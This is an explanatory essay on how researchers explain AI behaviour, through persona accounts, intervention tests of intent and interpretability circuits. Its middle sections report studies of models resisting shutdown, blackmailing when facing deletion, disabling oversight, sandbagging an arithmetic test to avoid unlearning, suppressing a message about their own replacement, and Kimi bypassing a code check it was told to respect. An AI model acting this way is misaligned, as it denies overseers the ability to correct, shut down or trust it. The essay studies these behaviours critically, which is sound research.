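Marks and colleagues extend the role-play view to models that have had further training. In their account, a language model first learns to predict text by simulating all kinds of people and characters. To write a sensible continuation of a story about two colleagues competing for a job, for instance, the model must keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Later training refines one character, the Assistant. Anthropic writes in its *persona selection model*, a plainer version of the argument, that users are talking "not to the AI itself but to a character". Marks and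 colleagues think it may be a mistake to ascribe beliefs to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant.

Their account helps explain some odd results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. If training makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would write such code unasked, a malicious character is one likely outcome. The same code no longer had this effect when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The account would lead us to expect this, because someone who supplies insecure code on request is only following instructions.

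But explaining behaviour by a character can be as flexible as explaining it by beliefs and goals, because almost any behaviour would suit some character. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it was, answered no, then corrected itself, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining two versions of the Assistant, one that says no to simple arithmetic questions because they might be tricks and one that is knowledgeable. They acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour counts for or against their account. To make the explanation checkable, they would have to predict which questions would produce a conflict between the two versions.

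They also leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does. At one extreme, the network runs the character as an operating system runs a program, and has no aims itself. At the other, it has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as a mask. In between, it may have learned simple habits of switching between characters, for example in ways that keep a user engaged, even though none of the characters has that aim.

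One experiment complicates the claim that preferences belong only to the Assistant. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than reply to, an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many versions of the test, it favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, while the base model it was built on was typically close to even. The preference had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues do not think this or their other observations settle which view is right.

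A few words of context can change these beliefs, whichever entity holds them. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to give up this identity. When other prompts gave it an obviously fictional role, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" also did not have the same lasting effect as telling it that it was Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself, whereas the fictional prompts only gave it a role.

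On this evidence, the same false statement by a model about its own identity could be an honest mistake in one conversation and a performance in another. Researchers therefore can't assume that a belief they establish in one context still holds in the next. If a bank wants to explain a loan decision by what its language model believed about the applicant, it would have to question the model with the same instructions and documents the model had when it made the decision.

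## Testing a claimed motive by changing the situation

A claim about an AI system's motive needs a test like the robot's battery swap. If an AI assistant deleted a warning to avoid being replaced, it should delete such warnings less often when nobody plans to replace it.

### Acting in order to cause something

*The Reasons that Agents Act* uses this idea to define intention. An agent acts in order to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for it if that action were also certain to cause the outcome. For example, Alice would no longer want to water her plants if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them in order to make them grow.

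The formal version uses expected utility, which is how good an action's results are for the agent, averaged over everything that might happen. Suppose Alice assigns a utility of 10 to her plants growing and −2 to the trouble of watering them.

1. Calculate the expected utility of what she does. Watering gives her 10 − 2 = 8.
2. Choose an alternative action (not watering) and a set of outcomes to test (the plants grow).
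3. Calculate the expected utility of the alternative, with those outcomes fixed as they would have been if she had watered. Alice now gets her plants for no trouble, which gives 10.
4. Compare the two. If the alternative is now at least as good, and no smaller set of outcomes would have made it so, she intended those outcomes.

If π is the agent's actual policy (its rule for choosing actions), π̂ the alternative and Y the set of outcomes, the comparison in step 4 is

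E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

The condition about smaller sets excludes side effects, such as watering also wetting the garden path. If we fix only the wet path, not watering gives Alice 0, which is less than 8, so she did not water in order to wet the path. Fixing the path and the growth together would pass the comparison, but growth alone would pass it too, so the condition excludes the path. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money likewise does not intend to destroy a car that he knows the fire will reach. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers such near-certain side effects, but the definition leaves this out.

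Intended outcomes include means to an end. If a robot resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee, it intends to stay on, even if it has no use for staying on once the coffee has arrived.

An outsider can't usually see an agent's utilities, so the paper also gives a behavioural test, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. The researchers proved that this test agrees with the utility-based version for an agent that makes the best choice under every possible change to its surroundings and took its original action only because it was strictly better, but few real systems meet these conditions. The test would also count a heater that switches off when the room is warm as heating the room intentionally. The researchers accept that the test covers a broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational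 agent.

A complete test is impractical even in a simple game. The CoinRun agent ran past a coin right in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. To show that the coin was no part of its reasons, the researchers would have had to test every combination of outcomes that included the coin.

### Trying the test on GPT-4

A language model's situation is its prompt, so one way to change the situation is to add a sentence to the prompt. In one example, a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 gave the first answer in order to get the user to seek medical help.

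In another example, the researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It didn't hint if the user brought up bananas first, but it still did if the user brought up apples. When the researchers also told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" and then moved on, as one would expect if "monkey" was a means to an end.

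In a third example, the test gave a misleading result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. By the test's logic, GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped once the user claimed to know how. But the added sentence also named the explosive. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until then, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. One could check this with a prompt that names the explosive but doesn't say the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that too, the name would be enough to explain the refusal.

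These are single exchanges, so they illustrate the method but don't establish how GPT-4 usually behaves. The method also relies on assumptions that can fail. The tester has to judge whether a differently worded answer is a real change in behaviour. The system has to adapt to changes roughly as a rational agent would, and the researchers say it is unclear how far language models do this. The tester's picture of the situation also has to match the system's. In a philosophers' example that the paper repeats, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. An observer who knew the man's plan and the victim's name would wrongly conclude that he had hit the pedestrian on purpose.

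### Why Kimi took a shortcut

A developer may have to answer such questions quickly after a model does something alarming. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical company whose model deletes the code that monitors it. If the model did this out of confusion, perhaps while trying to make the program faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way round the filter.

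The post calls investigating such incidents "model forensics". An action counts as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. In *Model Incrimination* (2026), the paper behind the post, Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated six cases of worrying behaviour. They first read the model's written reasoning for ideas about its motive, without assuming it was accurate, and then tested those ideas by changing the situation.

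In one case, a user asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, to set up a program that checks a software library for a certain type of error before anyone saves a change to it. Kimi then had to save a change of its own, but the library already contained a great many of these errors, so the new check blocked the change. Kimi could either fix them all or violate the prompt by saving its work without fixing them. It took the shortcut in 13 percent of runs. In its reasoning, Kimi often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

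The post describes the simplest experiments from this investigation.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids laborious work | The fewer errors there are to fix, the less often it should take the shortcut | The rate fell smoothly with the number of errors |
| Kimi mistakenly thinks that it should leave the errors alone | When asked about the task in the third person, it should sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
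| Kimi knows that the user would disapprove | After a shortcut, it should more often choose a narrow review that would not catch it | It did not |

The first result doesn't prove laziness by itself. Fewer errors also make the job easier to finish, so a model that gave up because it couldn't fix them all would show the same pattern. The second result is stronger evidence, because it shows that Kimi could work out what the user wanted. The researchers, who had further evidence, concluded that Kimi tends to prefer actions that take less effort.

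They were much less sure about the third explanation. They found no substantial evidence that Kimi knew it was acting against the user's wishes, but their test could have missed such knowledge. Kimi could have known that the user would object and still have chosen the broad review. It might have suspected a test, not understood that a narrow review would hide the shortcut, or been willing to cut a corner but not to cover it up.

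The post advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction like this fails, unless they have strong reason to think the test would have detected the motive. They could get such a reason by giving the same choice of reviews to a model they had trained to hide its shortcuts. If that model chose the narrow review and Kimi did not, Kimi's choice would be stronger evidence against the motive.

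### Removing one reason at a time

Kimi's shortcut seems to have had one main cause, but other behaviour has several, and removing only one of them can give a misleading answer. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz studied an earlier case in which a related model, Kimi K2.5, had to improve an email asking investors for money. In the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced the review with a dull document.

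Its motive might have been concern about human rights, the law or the investors' money. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate from 65 to 35 percent, about three times the effect of removing any other single factor. The rate fell to about 3 percent only when the researchers removed several factors together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself but reduced the rate once they had removed some of the other factors, so anyone who tested the country alone would have wrongly concluded that it was irrelevant.

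How often Kimi disclosed the surveillance also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, but in only 29 percent of those to a reporter, 23 percent of those to a regulator and 11 percent of those to landlords. If Kimi's only motive had been to stop the surveillance, it should have told the regulator at least as often as the board, so the recipient's financial stake in the company seems to have mattered too.

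Ambiguous instructions can also make a model's motive hard to identify. Kroiz and Singh's version of a well-known test gave DeepSeek R1 a document saying that if it scored above 50 percent in arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn some of what it knew. R1 scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of runs, although it could get nearly everything right. It may have been trying to follow instructions rather than preserve itself, because in its reasoning it often quoted a line saying that the developers wanted to find out whether they could deploy it, and took this as an instruction to score low. When the line was removed and the document was revised in other ways, the rate of low scores fell to 6.5 percent in one version and 4.2 percent in another. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6 percent to zero.

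Kroiz and Singh conclude that confusion about what the user wanted fully explains the low scores. But besides clarifying what the user wanted, their revisions made the document longer and either marked the passage about consequences as one for models to ignore or moved it to a list of past changes. As a result, a model that did care about its deployment might have paid less attention to the threat. To separate the two explanations, one could keep the threat prominent and add only a plain statement that the user wants the highest possible score.

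### Why models interfered with their own shutdown

A dispute about an experiment by Palisade Research centres on the same two explanations, self-preservation and unclear instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Palisade gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

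The models may have resisted shutdown in order to survive or, like the robot that fetches coffee, only to finish the task, since the user had asked them to solve the problems. The definition of intention suggests a way to tell, which is to let the model finish the problems first and then ask it to shut down. A model that only wanted to finish should now comply, whereas one that wanted to survive should still resist.

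Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran this test in 2025 in their own version of the experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all complied every time. The team also tried keeping the conflict but clarifying the instructions, telling the models that shutting down took priority over the maths and, as Thorstad reports, explaining how to comply. Resistance disappeared. It did not return when the team also told the models to expect that a newer system would replace them, which should have provoked any model with a strong wish to survive. The team concluded that the models had originally been unsure which of the user's two instructions mattered more.

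Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, and its results are the main evidence against attributing all the resistance to ambiguity. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to zero in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Adding that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent when Palisade told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, so its account doesn't explain why that model needed such forceful wording. The team did try Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the experiment, and they worked less well than the team's instructions, so some of the disagreement is about wording.

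Thorstad thinks the experiment provides little evidence about whether people could shut down a system that was about to cause a catastrophe. It used one task, in which resisting did no significant harm, and once the models were told not to resist, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the other 12 models could even count against widespread resistance. That depends on which results one uses, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 before they were given that instruction.

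The DeepMind results also give some reason for concern. A model that resists shutdown to finish its work is treating staying on as a means to a goal, and staying on is useful for most goals. A clear instruction may outweigh this reasoning without removing it, and users won't always think of the right instruction. On the evidence so far, these models did not have a strong wish to survive for its own sake, but they may have had a weak one that instructions overrode. Gemini's reasoning also often treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle, so the model may not have taken the threat seriously.

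### The comparison with talking apes

Researchers have made the same kind of mistake about animals. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare studies of AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". People took this as an invented phrase, though she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Koko, a gorilla, learned over 1,000 signs. The researchers raised the apes almost like children, recorded their most impressive feats and did not work out how often such feats would occur by chance.

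The psychologist Herb Terrace began with similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But he filmed every interaction between Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. He also proposed that the apes had merely learned to make signs for things they liked, more or less at random, until someone gave them those things. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

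Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. They ask for fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions, clearer theories and less unwarranted talk of what models think and want. In one experiment they review, a model's prompt included an instruction to achieve its goal "at all costs". The model then learned that its developers had a different goal, and it sometimes disabled their oversight to pursue its own. A dull explanation, like Terrace's, would be that the model was following the prompt. Running the same scenario without "at all costs" could test this.

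A similar test weakened a well-known result in which several models blackmailed a fictional employee when they faced deletion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a study that removed one prompt instruction, which told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 percent. Most of the original behaviour therefore depended on that instruction, though the remaining 18 percent still needs explaining.

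Defenders of this research can reply that some of it aims only to show that a model can behave in a certain way. If a developer claims that its model never blackmails anyone, a single case refutes the claim, however long the researchers searched for it and whatever the motive was. Such a demonstration needs a control condition only if someone uses it to argue that the model wanted to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems might come to scheme, including the many human schemes described in their training data, and say that they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. Better methods are also easier to apply to AI systems than they were to apes. Researchers can clear an AI system's memory and repeat the same situation 1,000 times with one detail changed, which they couldn't do with the chimpanzee Nim.

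### Twelve factors and 600,000 runs

A later study from the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues also worked, did something close to this. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) published their plan before collecting data, then tested 23 language models in 11 scenarios, for a total of 628,653 runs. Each scenario gave the model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning acting on its own in ways that violated norms or people's intentions. For example, an assistant sorting a chief executive's messages could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

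The researchers varied 12 factors independently of one another. They called six of them strategic, because these should matter to an agent that is pursuing a goal:

- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what people in the scenario wanted
- whether the model faced a threat such as replacement
- whether someone would review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
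- whether people could read its reasoning

The six non-strategic factors included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material.

They studied changes in behaviour because a rate on its own is hard to interpret. Suppose a new model interferes with its shutdown less often than an old one. It may care less about surviving, or it may just be less inclined to interfere with anything people have set up. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the model would respond to a threat to its survival that doesn't involve a shutdown procedure.

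They measured the changes with odds ratios. An odds ratio shows how many times larger the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), become when a factor changes. The table shows what an odds ratio of 2 does to three different rates.

| Rate before | Odds before | Odds after doubling | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 33% | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 96% | 24 to 1 | 48 to 1 | 98% |

Percentage points would make the second change look far bigger than the first, although the behaviour became about twice as common in the first case and only one and a half times as common in the second. In the statistical model, each factor *F* adds a certain amount *c* to the logarithm of the odds, starting from a base level *b* for each model and scenario:

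logit P(unsanctioned behaviour) = *b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + *c*₂(*F*₂) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)

A factor that adds 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. According to *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, a stated goal or a conflict of goals typically multiplied the odds by about 1.5. That would raise a 2 percent rate to about 3 percent, or a 50 percent rate to 60 percent.

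The researchers then estimated how much of the behaviour each group of factors explained. Suppose that the strategic factors alone improve the model's fit to the data by 60 points, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors contribute 60 points if they are added to the model first, and 100 − 50 = 50 if they are added last. The researchers divide the average of these, 55, by the total of 100 to get a strategic share of 55 percent.

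The actual share was slightly over half. For most of the 17 models with conclusive data, it was between 30 and 70 percent. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable, though more capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's.

The institute thinks the result supports the claim that earlier alarming cases were partly signs of genuine misalignment in those situations, but notes that a different choice of factors could have given a different split. The labels are also open to question. The study counts a stated goal as strategic, but a prompt that tells a model to put business results first is also an instruction, and a model that simply follows instructions would respond to it. Similarly, when Järviniemi and colleagues read the responses behind one especially large effect of goal conflict, they found the latest Claude models asking the user for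 clarification instead of sending an urgent email. The conflict may simply have given the models a good reason to ask.

The factor closest to the definition of intention is whether the unsanctioned action would work. If an assistant withholds an email to keep its recipient uninformed, it should have less reason to do so when the user is meeting the recipient later that day anyway. Varying this factor had only small effects. The researchers take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences and responded more to prominent features of the story. They add that the models may have missed the relevant details, which were often subtler than the several paragraphs describing a threat or a conflict.

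### Searching for misbehaviour and then explaining it

In the first scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues tried, the models typically did nothing wrong. They revised the scenarios until unsanctioned behaviour appeared, as other researchers have done. This can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers searching for a behaviour create the pattern they later claim to discover.

Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a company threatens to replace a model, and runs each version 20 times. The model's true rate of misbehaviour is 5 percent in every version, with or without the threat. By luck alone, there is roughly a four in five chance that at least one version will produce misbehaviour in 3 or more of its 20 runs, a rate of at least 15 percent. The team keeps that version, removes the threat and runs it again. The rate will probably fall back towards 5 percent, and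 the team will conclude that the threat had at least tripled it.

Running the chosen version again with the threat still in place would expose this mistake, but not a subtler one. If the team adjusted the wording until it produced the behaviour with a threat present, the wording may depend on the threat by accident. Removing almost any other detail might then have reduced the behaviour just as much, and that reduction would not show that the detail motivated the model.

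Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their revisions on randomly chosen combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models. They kept changes that made unsanctioned behaviour more common on average, not just when the model was under threat. They think this largely protects their comparisons between factors. The scenarios still aren't typical of ordinary use, because the researchers designed them to produce bad behaviour. The Claude 4.5 models' reasoning also often included statements that they might be in a test, and the researchers warn that this makes those models' results harder to interpret.

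## Explanations from the system's internal workings

Changing a prompt can show that an instruction or a threat affects what a model does, but it reveals little about what happens between the prompt and the reply. A mechanistic explanation claims that certain parts of the system, working in a certain order, produced the output, and that changing those parts would have changed it in a particular way. For example, an engineer who thinks a timer sends the cleaning robot home could disconnect the timer. If the robot still leaves at minute 60, either the explanation is wrong or the robot has a second timer.

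A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. Other parts, called attention heads, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. None of the model's parts is labelled with its function.

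Researchers have to work out which of these numbers matter and what they do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) say that a complete explanation has a "where" and a "what". The "where" is a circuit, the subset of the network's parts that produces the behaviour. The "what" is the series of steps those parts carry out.

### Removing, copying and amplifying

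Suppose a model correctly answers "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King* that requires it to first identify the main character, Simba. A researcher suspects that 12 particular neurons are responsible for the step from Simba to Scar. There are three basic ways to test this.

1. Remove the neurons' contribution, for example by setting them to zero while the model processes the question.
2. Copy an internal state from another run. The researcher asks the model who the main character is, records the 12 neurons, and writes those values into the run with the harder question. This is known as patching.
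3. Amplify a neuron, or a pattern of activity across many neurons, and see whether the output shifts towards whatever it supposedly represents.

To measure the result, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses the margin *m*, the score for "Scar" minus the score for "Simba". The share of the margin that a group of neurons accounts for is

(*m* before − *m* after) / *m* before

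The numbers in this table are invented.

| Change to the model | Score for "Scar" | Score for "Simba" | Margin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 4 | |
| 12 random neurons set to zero | 12 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.5% |
| 12 chosen neurons set to zero | 10 | 9 | 1 | 75% |
| 12 chosen neurons copied from the easier question | 9 | 10 | −1 | 125% |

The margin is the logarithm of the odds between the two words. At a margin of 4, "Scar" is about 55 times as likely as "Simba", and at 1 it is still almost three times as likely. A share above 100 percent means that the other answer is now more likely. In Yavuz's experiments with three small models, copying 12 neurons did this for 28 of 32 two-step questions, while copying 12 random neurons never did.

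Removing a part of a model can mislead, because the model may need that part for reasons unrelated to the question it is answering. Similarly, cutting a radio's power cable silences the news even though the cable doesn't carry it. Yavuz found neurons like this in a model choosing between two capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut the margin between them by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also did almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every country. The neurons supplied a constant signal that the model needed, and nothing suggested that they held information about Paris in particular.

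Copying needs a similar control because, in the two-step questions, copying values from an unrelated question also removed most of the margin, typically 85 to 92 percent. Some of the shift from "Scar" to "Simba" was therefore due to disruption alone.

A share of zero can mislead too. If a network has two routes to an answer and either is sufficient, removing only one will have no effect, so researchers have to remove both to see that they matter.

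### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied such tests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of Claude using 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others and kept the most important connections. The resulting diagram describes the second network, so they treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it by changing activations in Claude itself.

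For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram included features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, Claude answered "Sacramento".

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude answered 95. The diagram showed two parallel calculations. One approximated the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other found only the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

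When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same two calculations. Claude's reply shows why 95 is correct but doesn't describe how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process.

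The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude filled in the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed Claude's answer to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

This is good evidence that the feature controls the last digit, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A better test would be to return to 36 + 59 and swap in a pair that doesn't carry, such as 1 and 2. The answer should then be 83 if the model carries, because no 1 is added to the tens, and 93 if it combines a last digit with a separate estimate near 92.

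The researchers say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each diagram applies to only one prompt. It treats the attention heads' behaviour as fixed, so it omits any effects that features have by redirecting attention.

### Planned rhymes

The mechanism contradicted a humanlike account of the model's behaviour in the addition case, but a mechanism can also support one. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". A humanlike account would be that Claude planned the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues instead expected to find that it wrote the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

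Researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there changed the words in the middle of the line to ones that led up to "habit". Suppressing both features and adding one for "green", taken from another poem, made "green" the likely ending when done at the line break, but had no effect at any other token. Across 25 more poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time. One second line that had ended in "peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

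The whole line had changed to suit its new ending, so "it planned the rhyme" is a reasonable description of what happened. The same test could have shown that description to be false. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed these features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned these observations into a definition of planning. A model plans if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Reading the later word from the activations is not enough to show planning, because one could also predict the future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and that model has no need to plan.

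The simplest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an" because the word after that is "accountant". In models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, suppressing features for "accountant" and similar words made the models less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had got the article wrong. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", which is more common and which the models tended to choose anyway.

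The same models did much less planning in verse. The researchers suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for ordinary rhymes. But the words before it led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words had, so the models were selecting a sound without building the line towards it.

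*What's the plan?* (2026) measures such preparation by deleting the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second line, then having the model fill in the missing word. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" without having seen the first line, it must have got the word from the rest of the second line.

A model can also represent a rhyme internally without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's activations. In the largest models of three families, the probes predicted the coming rhyme well from activations at the line break. The researchers then replaced these activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme 63 percent of the time at the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and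 Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line.

Ma and Rui traced Gemma's rhyme to five attention heads. Copying any one head had no measurable effect, and copying the top three did almost nothing. But copying all five changed the rhyme 57 percent of the time in their strictest test, which was about 90 percent of the effect of copying the entire state. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would have concluded that none mattered, just as someone who changed only the country in Kimi's surveillance case would have thought the country was irrelevant.

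### A plan inside a game-playing network

The most thorough test of planning used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning ahead helps because a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by trial and error, with no built-in simulator of the game or planning program. They would say that it planned only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

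First they trained probes to predict two things about each square of the board from the agent's activations: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. This comparison matters because a probe that could solve the puzzle on its own would reveal nothing about the agent.

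The probes' readings, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, a longer path that worked replaced one that led nowhere. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

The researchers then edited the plan. In specially designed levels, the agent could take a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. The researchers added the pattern that the probes had learned for "never" to the squares of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction the route followed. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

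| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned patterns | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, learned patterns | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

A control is necessary because even random patterns, which contained no information about routes, often sent the agent the long way round. Their success varied widely from one pattern to another. The learned patterns did much better on average, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plan. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples that the researchers chose and described.

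Researchers had to move the coin to discover that "it wants the coin" was false of the CoinRun agent. Here, an observer can read the arrows and make a testable prediction, before the box moves, that the agent will push it round the wall. The intentional and mechanistic explanations describe the same thing, at least for this agent and this sense of "plan".

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

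More than one explanation can pass the same intervention test. Méloux and colleagues showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods give the same outputs, so only the internal steps could show which one a network uses.

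The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as logical steps that fitted its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also took two candidate methods for computing XOR and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as they would if the network used that method. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both methods.

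The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but did not eliminate the problem.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently, though they think someone would have to show why. Yavuz looked for the same problem in real language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of the 12 chosen neurons. For the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. In 17 of the 28 questions where all 12 neurons together changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model was less sure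 of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to change the answer can use either subset. But suppose that one circuit in a bank's model produces a refusal based on the applicant's debts, another produces it based on the applicant's district, and either circuit is sufficient. A report that mentioned only the first would be accurate, but it would omit that the applicant would have been refused even with no debts.

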